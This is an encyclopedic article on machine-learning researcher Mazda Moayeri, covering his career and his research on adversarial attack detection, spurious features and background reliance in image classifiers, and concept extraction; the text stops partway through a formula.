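# Mazda Moayeri: career and research on the reliability of vision models

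## Who is Mazda Moayeri, and how has his career run?

Mazda Moayeri is a machine-learning researcher who studies how AI models fail, especially image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "ship". Much of his work concerns classifiers that recognise an object by something that usually appears beside it, and so make mistakes when it is missing. He completed his PhD at the University of Maryland in 2025 under the computer scientist Soheil Feizi, with internships at Meta and Microsoft Research, and now appears to work at Meta as a research scientist.

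### The basic terms

Moayeri's doctoral dissertation, *Trust through Transparency* (2025), illustrates the problem with cows. Most photographs of cows show them in pastures, so a classifier trained on such photographs can learn to treat grass as good evidence for "cow". It may then fail to recognize the cows of Corsica, which are often photographed on the beach.

Here, grass is a spurious feature, and the cow's horns and muzzle are core features. Singla and Feizi (2021) defined these terms for image classification in *Salient ImageNet*. A core feature is always part of what defines the object, while a spurious feature tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it. They give the example of fingers, which are a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

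Ordinary testing does little to reveal that a model relies on grass to recognize cows. Developers usually draw the training and test pictures from the same pool, so the cows stand on grass in both sets and the model still scores well. To catch the fault, developers need pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows. These are hard to gather, and someone has to suspect that the model relies on grass before looking for them.

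The pool is very often ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image classifiers. Each photograph has one label for the whole picture, and nothing marks which pixels belong to the object. The labels alone therefore cannot show whether a classifier used the object or its background.

In an adversarial example, an attacker deliberately makes a classifier fail by changing a photograph's pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Feizi treats such attacks as one form of "distributional shift", a gap between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The other form is natural, as when a self-driving car encounters weather or light that its training data lacked. He drew the distinction in *Feizi Receives ONR Young Investigator Award to Advance Reliable AI* (2022), a news item from UMIACS,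 the Maryland computing institute where he holds an appointment. The cow on the beach is also a natural shift, since nobody has tampered with the picture.

Researchers often examine a model's embeddings to find out what it has learned. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a picture or a text internally. Pictures that the model treats as similar get lists that lie close together, so researchers can measure the distances and directions between them. If a classifier relies heavily on grass to recognize cows, its embedding of an empty meadow may lie near its embeddings of cows.

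### Before Maryland

Moayeri studied mathematics and computer science at Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in California, from 2016 to 2020. The dates come from *Mazda Moayeri*, a profile on The Org, an online directory of company staff. According to the profile, in 2019 he was a software engineering intern at the job-search company Indeed, where he trained and analysed machine-learning models, and he also studied deep learning and distributed computing at ETH Zürich, the Swiss technical university.

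The Zürich stay led to a workshop paper, the earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. In *Neural Symbolic Music Genre Transfer Insights*, Brunner, Moayeri and colleagues (2019) tried to convert music automatically from one genre to another, such as from classical to jazz. They worked with files that store notes rather than sound. They trained two generators, one for each direction of the transfer, against networks trained to distinguish generated music from real music. They built on an existing design of this kind by adding self-attention, which lets every note in a passage influence every other, and spectral normalisation, which steadies the training.

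The additions strengthened the transfer in two of the three pairs of genres, as measured with a separate genre classifier. Self-attention also heavily altered the original piece. The team measured this by dividing the number of notes the system had added or removed by the number of notes in the source. The older design scored 0.92, spectral normalisation alone lowered the score to 0.52, and self-attention alone raised it to 2.11, or about two changed notes for every note in the original. Twelve people from the lab ranked transferred snippets by how much of the source survived, and their rankings broadly agreed with the measure.

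One part of the paper examines what a classifier bases its answer on, a question Moayeri later took up with images. To find out which notes the genre classifier relied on, the team made saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input that most influence a model's output. A few notes dominated each map. In jazz pieces, these often formed a sequence in the low range, where a listener would expect the bass line. Brunner and colleagues called their findings preliminary and warned that the method cannot capture complex dependencies between notes.

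### The doctorate and the Reliable AI Lab

He began the PhD in September 2020, in Feizi's Reliable AI Lab. Feizi finished his own doctorate at MIT in 2016, did postdoctoral research at Stanford and joined Maryland in 2018. AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, a conference speaker page, lists the lab's subjects as including resistance to adversarial attacks, interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs), false statements by language models, and ways to tell whether a text or image came from an AI. The lab is fairly young. The first PhD graduates on its page, the University of Maryland's *The Lab & Beyond*, finished in 2022, and Moayeri is one of four from 2025. Much of the lab's money has come from the US government. The Science Coalition's profile *Dr. Soheil Feizi* (2025) names the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office among his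 funders. Feizi won the Navy grant in 2022 for work on natural and adversarial threats together, and Moayeri published on that combination the same year.

In his dissertation acknowledgments, Moayeri writes that he would not be where he is without Feizi, who gave him a chance. He describes himself on arrival as a 21-year-old from "a tiny liberal arts college" who was interested in deep learning for music. He recalls spending his first semester, during the pandemic, isolated and unsure where to begin, until Feizi gave him the push he needed to overcome his fear of failure. People write acknowledgments to express gratitude, so this is one side of the story, but it fits the publication record. His first paper from Maryland, on detecting adversarial attacks, came out in August 2021 with Feizi as the only co-author.

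He then published three conference papers in 2022, all on how classifiers use an object and its surroundings. According to The Org, he also received a master's degree from Maryland that year. In 2023 he turned to sorting images by their spurious features and describing a model's internal concepts in words, using methods that need less hand labelling.

On 18 December 2023 he took his preliminary exam, where he presented his thesis plan. In the abstract for the talk, *Towards Reliable Deep Learning via Efficient Interpretation and Intervention* (Moayeri, 2023), he wrote that tools for interpreting models are hard to use at scale because a person often has to review their output. He proposed to begin with hand-annotated test sets and move towards automation, with other AI models doing part of the inspection. The biography beside the abstract lists a scholarship from the ARCS Foundation, a charity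 that supports science students in the United States. It also lists earlier affiliations with Meta AI, ETH Zürich, UCLA and the National Institutes of Health, but gives no dates or details for the last two.

Moayeri planned a thesis on the limitations of vision models, but the finished version also covers language models and image generators. It is titled "Trust through Transparency: Towards Reliable AI for All" and dated 31 January 2025. Feizi chaired the committee, whose other members were Tom Goldstein, Hal Daumé III, Katie Shilton and Behtash Babadi.

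Each chapter of the dissertation, apart from the introduction and a short closing chapter, is an abridged conference paper. Moayeri counts ten papers that he led: three at NeurIPS, two each at ICLR and FAccT, and one each at CVPR, ICML and ICCV. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the main general conferences in machine learning, CVPR and ICCV are the leading ones in computer vision, and FAccT deals with fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. An eleventh paper, on describing a classifier's failures in words, has a short chapter because he advised on it as a later author. The first part of the dissertation covers spurious features in vision models, and the second covers ways to find and repair weaknesses using other models. The last part covers gaps between countries in language models' factual recall and classifiers' performance, and the copying of artists' styles by image generators.

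### Collaborators and internships

Sahil Singla was Moayeri's most important early collaborator. Singla was finishing his own PhD with Feizi when he and Moayeri began working together, and Moayeri thanks him for taking on a partner who was still new to research. Singla had already built a method for finding core and spurious features across ImageNet, which became the starting point for several joint papers, including one that ranks images by how strongly spurious features appear in them.

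Moayeri wrote two other papers in 2022 with different collaborators. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) measured how much classifiers depend on an object and how much on its background. Coauthor Phillip Pope was at Maryland, and Yogesh Balaji, a graduate of Feizi's lab, had moved to the chip company NVIDIA. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, which has a large mathematical part, Moayeri, fellow Maryland student Kiarash Banihashem and Feizi argued that training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at handling natural shifts in data.

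Keivan Rezaei joined a little later and remains a PhD student in the lab. He and Moayeri wrote the 2023 papers that connect the internal representations of vision models to ordinary language. Rezaei was then a first author of the paper on describing failures, and Moayeri advised. Moayeri recalls these as some of Rezaei's first papers in graduate school, and he recalls the same about his work with Banihashem. Within about two years of his own uncertain start, Moayeri was helping newer students begin their research.

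Thomas Fel, a collaborator from outside Maryland, led a 2023 study of methods that automatically extract the concepts a vision model uses. Moayeri was fifth of its eight authors. Fel also invited Moayeri to speak at Brown University, and later became an author of the paper from Moayeri's Microsoft internship.

Maziar Sanjabi, a colleague at Meta, co-wrote the 2023 papers with Rezaei. Three other Meta colleagues, Michael Rabbat, Mark Ibrahim and Diane Bouchacourt, worked with Moayeri on classifying images from text descriptions. That project, which appeared at FAccT in 2024, aimed to stop a system from failing on unusual members of a class. Moayeri was also among the 41 people who wrote a 2024 introduction to vision-language models, which handle images and text together. Florian Bordes of Meta led that work.

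The Microsoft internship ran from June to September 2024. Moayeri worked with colleagues including Vibhav Vineet, Neel Joshi and Besmira Nushi to build an automatic way to break down a model's test results by the skills each question requires. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. In his acknowledgments he calls the internships "instrumental" to his development. His research at Microsoft tested the leading commercial models of the time, a change from his first Maryland papers, which dealt with classifiers trained on ImageNet.

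### Present position

The evidence for his current job is thin. The Org, a third-party directory, gives his title as research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Meta set up in 2025. But it dates his time at Meta "from February 2025 to October 2023", which is impossible. The entry most likely combines two periods, an internship in 2023 and a permanent job from February 2025. The biography from his preliminary exam described Meta AI as a past affiliation in December 2023, which fits an internship that had already ended. If he started the permanent job in February 2025, he joined directly after his dissertation and some months before the new division existed, so he would have worked in another part of the company first.

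The title is plausible, but the directory is the only source for it. The only Meta project in the entry is the image-classification method from his internship, which is no basis for crediting him with work on any of the company's models.

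## How did work on adversarial attacks lead him to spurious features?

Adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, links Moayeri's work on attacks to his work on spurious features. In 2021 he used it to strengthen a detector of attacks. A few months later he compared many image classifiers and found that adversarially trained ones depended more on the background of a picture than ordinary ones did. By the end of 2022 he had a partial mathematical explanation. The order of publication suggests a neater progression than his dissertation does, which puts the detector after the papers on spurious features, among methods that use one model to examine another.

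### Detecting attacks from a few examples

Adversarial training usually protects a model against only one kind of attack, and retraining a large model for every new kind takes a lot of computation. A detector flags suspicious images without changing the classifier, but most detectors needed many examples of an attack to recognise it. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) proposed SimCat, a detector designed to work with only a handful of examples.

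SimCat starts from SimCLR, an existing network that turns a picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. SimCLR was trained without class labels to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. Moayeri and Feizi kept this network fixed and added a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the picture if the total is positive. The classifier can learn a lot from a few examples because training has only 2,049 values to find and the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

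The method works only if clean and attacked pictures fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the embedding space. An earlier study gave Moayeri and Feizi some reason to hope they would. People looked at clean and attacked versions of a picture side by side for two seconds and said whether they were the same. The more often people noticed a difference, the further apart SimCLR placed the two versions, with a correlation of 0.85. Very different kinds of attack also moved the embeddings by similar distances. But distance alone doesn't show that attacks move embeddings in a roughly common direction, which a linear classifier needs. Plain pixel distance also matched people's judgements about as well. The detector's accuracy is therefore the main evidence for a flat boundary.

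On photographs of house numbers, the detector reached 77.3% accuracy with two attacked examples and 92.4% with 25, compared with 50% for guessing. ImageNet was harder because one detector had to cover eight attacks, including small pixel changes, recolouring and warping. Accuracy there was 68.5% with five examples of each attack and 79.2% with 100. A second version of SimCat identified which attack was used, with 40.7% accuracy from 25 examples of each and 58.1% from 100, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same linear method was less accurate on embeddings from a network trained with labels, by 11.8 points when identifying the attack with 25 examples.

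Results on unfamiliar attacks were uneven. When Moayeri and Feizi trained the detector on 20 examples of each of seven attacks and tested it on the eighth, its accuracy averaged 71.1%. On the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was 51.1%, about the same as random guessing.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to fool it and the classifier together. SimCat caught only 39.25% of pictures attacked this way. Moayeri and Feizi then applied adversarial training to the detector, adding evasive pictures to its training set over 20 rounds. The share it caught rose to 71.70%, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 73.21% to 73.55%. The procedure took about fifteen minutes. They report only one type of evasive attack, so another type might still get through.

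For this small detector, adversarial training had no visible cost. The next paper found one in full-sized classifiers.

### Noise on the object and noise behind it

Moayeri and colleagues say they undertook their 2022 study of image classifiers because they had seen accurate ones do much worse when noise covered the background of a picture than when it covered the object. These cases were not the norm, but they showed a sharp difference between how models and people recognise things. To measure how often this happens, the team needed outlines of the objects, which ImageNet lacks.

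They therefore built RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet pictures in ten everyday classes such as bird, deer, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each picture. They marked which of 18 attributes, such as horns, wings or wheels, were present and where each appeared. Of the 218 people who took an entrance test for this work, 90 passed.

The test adds random noise inside the outline, and then, separately, outside it. If accuracy falls further when the object is noisy, the model depends more on the object. The raw gap between the two accuracies can mislead, however, because a model that noise barely affects has little room to show a gap. The team corrected for this with a measure called relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS:

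RFS = (B − F) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

Here F is the accuracy with noise in the foreground, B is the accuracy with noise in the background, and M is the mean of the two. Suppose a model scores 0.70 with foreground noise and 0.80 with background noise. M is then 0.75, and the smaller of M and 1 − M is 0.25, so the RFS is 0.10 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.20. The denominator, 0.50, is the largest gap possible at that mean, which would come from scores of 0.50 and 1.00, so the observed gap is a fifth of the maximum. The RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model depends more on the background.

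The team compared ResNets, a standard family of classifiers built from convolutional layers, with vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, the network inside SimCat, had the next lowest. These two groups also lost the most accuracy when the team painted the background grey.

Earlier researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds with vulnerability to attack, so a model that resists attacks should have relied on backgrounds less. Saliency maps would not have exposed the problem, because they overlapped with the object about as much in models with very different relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). They were more useful for showing which cues the models used, such as water and coasts for ships and twigs for birds.

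The finding was still narrow because it came from ResNets of two sizes, all trained against one family of attacks. The paper offered no explanation for it. Noise of equal strength per pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, which could have skewed the result. The team repeated the test with total noise held equal, and the trends were nearly identical.

### Recognising objects that are not there

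RIVAL10 covers familiar objects that mostly fill the frame. Singla's work on Salient ImageNet pointed to harder cases. For each ImageNet class, Singla and his colleagues had inspected the five neural features that mattered most to an adversarially trained ResNet. A neural feature is a unit in the last layer before the output that responds to some visual pattern. For 15 classes, all five features responded to something other than the object.

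In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected outlines of the objects in these classes, which include dog sled, ski, snorkel, hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard. They then removed the object from each test picture in three ways: by greying out its pixels, by greying out a box around it to hide its shape too, and by filling the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 and of a small DeiT, a vision transformer of about the same size, to choose among the 15 classes, and then tested both models.

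| Accuracy (%) | Intact picture | Object greyed out | Box greyed out | Box filled from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.79 | 84.22 | 80.48 | 81.15 |
| ResNet50 | 94.25 | 75.94 | 69.39 | 67.38 |

Random guessing would score about 7%. The figures probably overstate the fault, since these models had to pick one of 15 classes and had no "none" option. If someone greys out the sled behind a team of dogs in the snow, "dog sled" is still the best answer available. The unmodified DeiT, however, chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes and still predicted the missing object more than half the time under every kind of removal, several times its rate on RIVAL10's pictures.

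The way the classes were chosen can't account for the weakness seen in the removal tests. The choice depended on an adversarially trained network, and RIVAL10 had just suggested that such networks favour backgrounds, but the models in those tests had ordinary training. The same weakness appeared in the noise test. At the lower of two noise levels, the retrained DeiT had an RFS of −0.19 and the ResNet50 −0.18, which means that noise in the background did more harm than noise on the object.

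Moayeri and colleagues trace part of the problem to the photographs. Objects in these classes tend to be small and away from the centre, often beside something easier to spot. A space bar, for example, is a plain strip at the edge of a picture full of detailed keys. Standard preprocessing crops each picture to its centre before classification. This removed at most a quarter of any RIVAL10 object, but it sometimes cut out a Hard ImageNet object completely, so a model could get the right label only from the context.

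Later work supports this explanation. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that ImageNet as a whole favours large, centred objects, and that small or off-centre objects tend to appear with strong background cues. It built a larger test from this observation, tried existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious features, and concluded that the problem needs specialised methods.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had already tried two repairs, both of which retrain only the last layer. One adds noise to the background during training and penalises sensitivity to it. The other uses a training set balanced between pictures with strong and weak spurious cues. The paper calls the improvement from combining them considerable, but the results are mixed. The ResNet50's accuracy on pictures with a grey box over the object fell from 69.39% to 63.64%, which is an improvement because the object was hidden, but its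 RFS worsened from −0.18 to −0.23.

The weakness also appears in language models that accept images. *SpurLens* (2025) tested such models on 100 ImageNet classes, using GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible spurious cues for each class. For the great white shark, the largest accuracy gap was 18.7 points in Llama 3.2 and 14.0 in GPT-4o mini, both for the cue "fish". For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, no model's largest gap exceeded 6.7 points. Picking the largest of 32 gaps makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the variation between classes resembles what Moayeri found in classifiers.

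### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

The paper on trade-offs appeared at NeurIPS 2022, as did *Hard ImageNet*. Following up on RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues asked why adversarial training should make a model rely more on backgrounds. They began with a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. The core features determine the answer, apart from random noise, while the spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information once those are known. All the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

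An attacker may change the features by at most ε, and the type of attack determines how the change is measured. In an L1 attack, it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. In an L2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an L∞ attack, it is only the largest change, so the attacker can alter every feature by up to ε.

For a given set of weights w, the worst attack increases the size of the model's error by exactly ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attack. Averaging the squared error over all inputs gives the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise:

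loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖)²

Here σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁². With no attack, ε is zero and the formula reduces to σ². As ε grows, large weights add more to the error under attack, so a model with smaller weights may do better even if its error without an attack is slightly higher.

For an L1 attack, ‖w‖ is the largest single weight. For an L2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. A model might put a weight of 1 on one feature or a weight of 0.25 on each of four. Spreading the weight cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.25 under an L1 attack and to 0.5 under an L2 attack, but leaves it at 1 under an L∞ attack. L1 and L2 training therefore reward a model for using more features, including spurious ones.

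Moayeri and colleagues also describe this as a game. If the model relies only on core features, the attacker directs the whole budget at them. The spurious features are weaker evidence, but they are left undisturbed, so the model does better by giving them some weight. The attacker must then divide the budget. The larger the budget, the more the model relies on spurious features, up to a limit. Under strong L1 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levels off at their share of all features, which would be 60% for a model with four core and six spurious features.

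L∞ training has this effect only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. If a spurious feature's values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to influence the prediction equally, so its penalty is also a third as large. A perturbation large enough to corrupt the core features may also be too small to change the spurious feature much. In photographs, for example, slight pixel changes might obscure the markings on a bird without making a lake look like a forest.

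The team then simulated a natural shift by randomly changing how the spurious features related to the core ones. Performance dropped more in models that used all the features than in models restricted to core features, which is the trade-off in the paper's title.

### Tests on photographs

To see whether real classifiers behave like the linear model, the team compared ordinary ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ResNets of the same sizes that other researchers had released. Ten of the 20 were trained against L2 attacks and ten against L∞ attacks.

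Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. All ten L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models lost more accuracy from a mismatched background than the ordinary ResNets did.

ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and swaps their backgrounds. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when the new background comes from a random class instead of the same class. Nine of the ten models trained against L2 attacks lost more than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks did, as expected by chance. The ResNet50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

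ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that people took at home, with unusual backgrounds and angles. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 75.80% to 56.13% for that same ResNet50 on ImageNet, so the team compared models fairly by dividing each one's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was lower for adversarially trained models. On ImageNet-C, which blurs or otherwise degrades the object and background together, the corresponding ratio stayed roughly constant. The extra loss seems specific to shifts that separate an object from its usual setting. But an unusual angle also changes how the object looks, so ObjectNet can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

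The team also tested the reverse effect by tinting small pictures red or green according to their class and training ordinary ResNets on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the models withstood attacks, as long as the tint still matched in the test. Earlier papers had attributed vulnerability to attacks to spurious features, but the tint was a spurious feature that protected the models. The team calls the example contrived, but it shows that the earlier claim doesn't always hold. In his dissertation, Moayeri concludes more broadly that fixing one weakness in a model may amplify another.

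### How far the trade-off holds

The proof covers less than the paper's title might suggest. It establishes the formula for the loss, which implies that the best weights under attack generally differ from the true ones and may include spurious features. The results on how reliance on spurious features grows with the attack budget come from solving small examples numerically. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their analysis treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, although the two can overlap in a photograph, as when the spurious feature is a colour. It also covers only the ideal result of adversarial training, not what a model learns from a limited set of examples.

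The team tested no models trained against L1 attacks, so that prediction remains untested on photographs. They repeated the work on six more architectures with similar results, but all of them were convolutional networks. The findings don't establish that vision transformers behave the same way, and RIVAL10 had found differences between the two families. In some cases, L∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds compared with ordinary training. The theory can explain why an L∞-trained model would ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would rely on one less than an ordinary model does. The team left this question for future research.

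*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial perturbations can increase or reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, depending on the data. When spurious features correlate with the labels but don't dominate them, L∞ perturbations reduce this reliance under a broad range of conditions. Reliance can still grow when the spurious feature separates the classes more easily than the core feature does. This is consistent with the uneven L∞ results of 2022 and suggests that the trade-off doesn't always hold. The evidence for the trade-off remains strongest for L2 training, where nearly every ResNet that Moayeri and his colleagues tested relied more on the background.

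## How did he find spurious features at scale and put a model's concepts into words?

For RIVAL10 and Hard ImageNet, Moayeri and his colleagues had objects outlined picture by picture, which would be far too slow for ImageNet's million photographs. Singla's approach took less work because he asked people about a network's neural features, and one feature responds to the same pattern in many pictures. Moayeri helped extend this work to every ImageNet class, then used the results to sort the pictures within each class. In 2023 he also began connecting models' embeddings to language, so that people could search for a concept by typing a phrase.

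### Judging features instead of pictures

Singla and Feizi started from an adversarially trained ResNet50, because the neural features of such networks tend to match patterns that people can recognise. The network has 2,048 features, too many to inspect for every class, so they selected the most influential ones for each class. For "bee", they averaged each feature's activation (how strongly it responds) over the pictures that the network labelled as bees, multiplied that average by the weight connecting the feature to the "bee" output, and kept the five features with the highest products.

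Five crowd workers then judged each feature. They saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the pictures altered to activate it even more. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous, as when one covered both a cougar and some wires and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers said whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the feature counted as spurious if most chose one of the last two. Of the 1,160 features judged across 232 classes, 160 counted as spurious.

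*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), to which Singla and Moayeri contributed equally, extended the study to the other 768 classes. Workers judged 5,000 class-feature pairs across all 1,000 classes and found 630 of them, in 357 classes, to be spurious. The same feature could be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, a feature that responded to mountains was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

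Five pictures are a small sample, so the team ran a second study to check whether each feature also responded to the same pattern in lower-ranked pictures. Workers looked at 15 of the 260 pictures in the class that most activated the feature. They confirmed 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones, so about one in eight spurious labels may not describe a consistent cue.

The team then tested 42 models by adding noise inside or outside the core regions. They adapted the score used for RIVAL10, where a higher score means more reliance on core features. Vision transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, in line with the RIVAL10 result. The lowest scores came from transformer versions of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that places images and texts in a shared embedding space. CLIP can do zero-shot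 classification, sorting images into classes by comparing them with text descriptions, without training on labelled examples.

Singla and colleagues also trained new ResNet50s with the background-noise method that they later tried on Hard ImageNet. Accuracy with a noisy background rose from 52.02% to 63.86%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 74.37% to 74.95%. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so the improvement with noisy backgrounds may not carry over to real changes of scene.

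### Sorting pictures by their spurious cues

ImageNet already contains some pictures that lack the usual cues, such as otters on land. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found these pictures by sorting each class by spuriosity, the degree to which a picture contains the spurious features of its class. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. For a picture x, the measure is:

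spuriosity(x) = average of (r − μ) / σ over the spurious features of the class

Here r is the feature's activation in that picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation across the class. If a class has two spurious features, a picture that is two standard deviations above the mean on the first and one standard deviation above the mean on the second has a spuriosity of 1.5. Pictures of otters in water rank near the top of their class for spuriosity, and pictures of otters on land rank near the bottom.

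The team defined the spurious gap as a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test pictures in a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. They measured it in 89 models across the 357 classes with at least one known spurious feature. Every model's average accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower when the cues were missing.

The gap varied more between classes than between models, with a variance 3.1 times as large. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' gaps. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues concluded that a model's training data affects this bias far more than its design or training method. This is plausible because nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, but these figures may overstate the effect. Each class's gap is based on only 20 pictures, the same ones for every model, so a few unusually hard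 pictures could widen the gap for all of them. Chance affects a model's average gap much less because that average is based on thousands of pictures.

Sorting also gave a different result for CLIP than the noise test did. Zero-shot CLIP models did better on low-spuriosity pictures than their accuracy on high-spuriosity ones would predict. One possible reason is that noise produces pictures unlike those a model normally encounters, an objection the team raises against such tests. The sorted pictures are all real photographs, though they may also differ in other ways, such as the animal's size or pose.

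To reduce the gap, the team retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-spuriosity training pictures from each of the 357 classes. This took minutes on a single graphics processor. The gap fell by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The team stopped training once the gap fell below 5%, so the size of the remaining gap partly reflects that decision. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap, which suggests that the improvement came from using low-spuriosity pictures.

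In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-spuriosity pictures, because these prominently showed a car and ImageNet has separate classes for cars. Many such pictures contain objects from more than one class but have only one "correct" label, which partly explains the lower accuracy. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the pictures ranked highest for spuriosity contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those ranked lowest. A drop in accuracy when the cue is present can therefore help people find doubtful labels.

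The method also works on other datasets without new adversarial training, because the team kept the robust ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer for each task. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, features used to classify hair colour responded to faces. The pictures that most activated the feature for brown hair showed people with brown skin, and those that activated it least showed people with light skin. Singla and Feizi had warned that their method might miss cues such as race, which a heatmap can't easily locate, but comparing the two ends of the ranking revealed this one.

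### Cues that the crowd method missed

Workers judged five features for "hummingbird", but none revealed that hummingbirds often appear at bird feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found the feeder, along with graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala", which the crowd method had also missed. They showed that four classifiers could label pictures of a feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present. Some of these pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

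Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the omission to the choice of features. The five most influential neural features for a class often respond to similar patterns, so a less common cue can go unnoticed. They instead used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a class's embeddings vary most. One researcher inspected ten directions per class in about 13 hours, and a second checked the cues the first found. They kept 322 spurious features in 233 classes, fewer than the 630 found by crowd workers, but they applied a stricter standard, under which the cue had to be enough to make the model predict the class without the object.

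They then built Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue but not the object. They included only pictures that had fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the set can't be used to measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. But it is evidence that the cues can mislead models in real photographs, which workers' judgements of a feature cannot establish.

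The choice of directions is also the subject of the study that Moayeri co-wrote with Thomas Fel. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for extracting concepts all solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each row of A is the embedding of one picture. The columns of V are concept vectors, directions in the embedding space that stand for concepts, and U records how much of each concept each picture contains. The methods set different limits. K-means clustering allows one concept per picture, principal component analysis requires directions at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative amounts. Sparse autoencoders, a kind of neural network, allow only a few concepts to be active at once.

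Fel and colleagues compared the first three on ten ImageNet classes. Principal component analysis reconstructed the embeddings most accurately, but its concepts changed most when the sample of pictures changed. Its instability score on a ResNet50 was 0.38, compared with 0.14 for non-negative factorisation and 0.08 for clustering. They favoured non-negative factorisation as a compromise, because clustering can't represent a picture that contains several concepts. They point out that principal component analysis can overlook a concept present in every picture, since it looks for variation. The approach that found the bird feeder might therefore miss a cue that nearly always accompanies its class.

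Another doubt is how much the altered pictures helped the crowd workers. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people learn from synthetic images that strongly activate a unit in a network. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right 68% of the time after seeing the synthetic images and 60% without any reference images. Other references, such as real photographs that strongly activated the unit, gave 66% to 67%. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that real photographs helped more than synthetic images.

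These experiments don't show that the labels in Salient ImageNet are wrong. They used a network with ordinary training, while Salient ImageNet used one with adversarial training, which makes altered pictures easier to interpret. Singla's workers also saw real photographs and heatmaps. But the results suggest that the altered copies may have added little, and that people can misread a feature even with good examples.

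### From a phrase to a concept vector

In both the crowd method and concept extraction, a person has to work out what a direction means. Earlier researchers had also started with a known concept and found its vector, but they had to collect example pictures for each concept. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) removed the need for examples by translating other models' embeddings into CLIP's space.

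The translation takes one linear layer. The team passed ImageNet's training pictures through both the model under study and CLIP, which gave two embeddings of each picture. They then found the matrix W and the constants b that minimise the average of:

‖Wᵀf(x) + b − c(x)‖²

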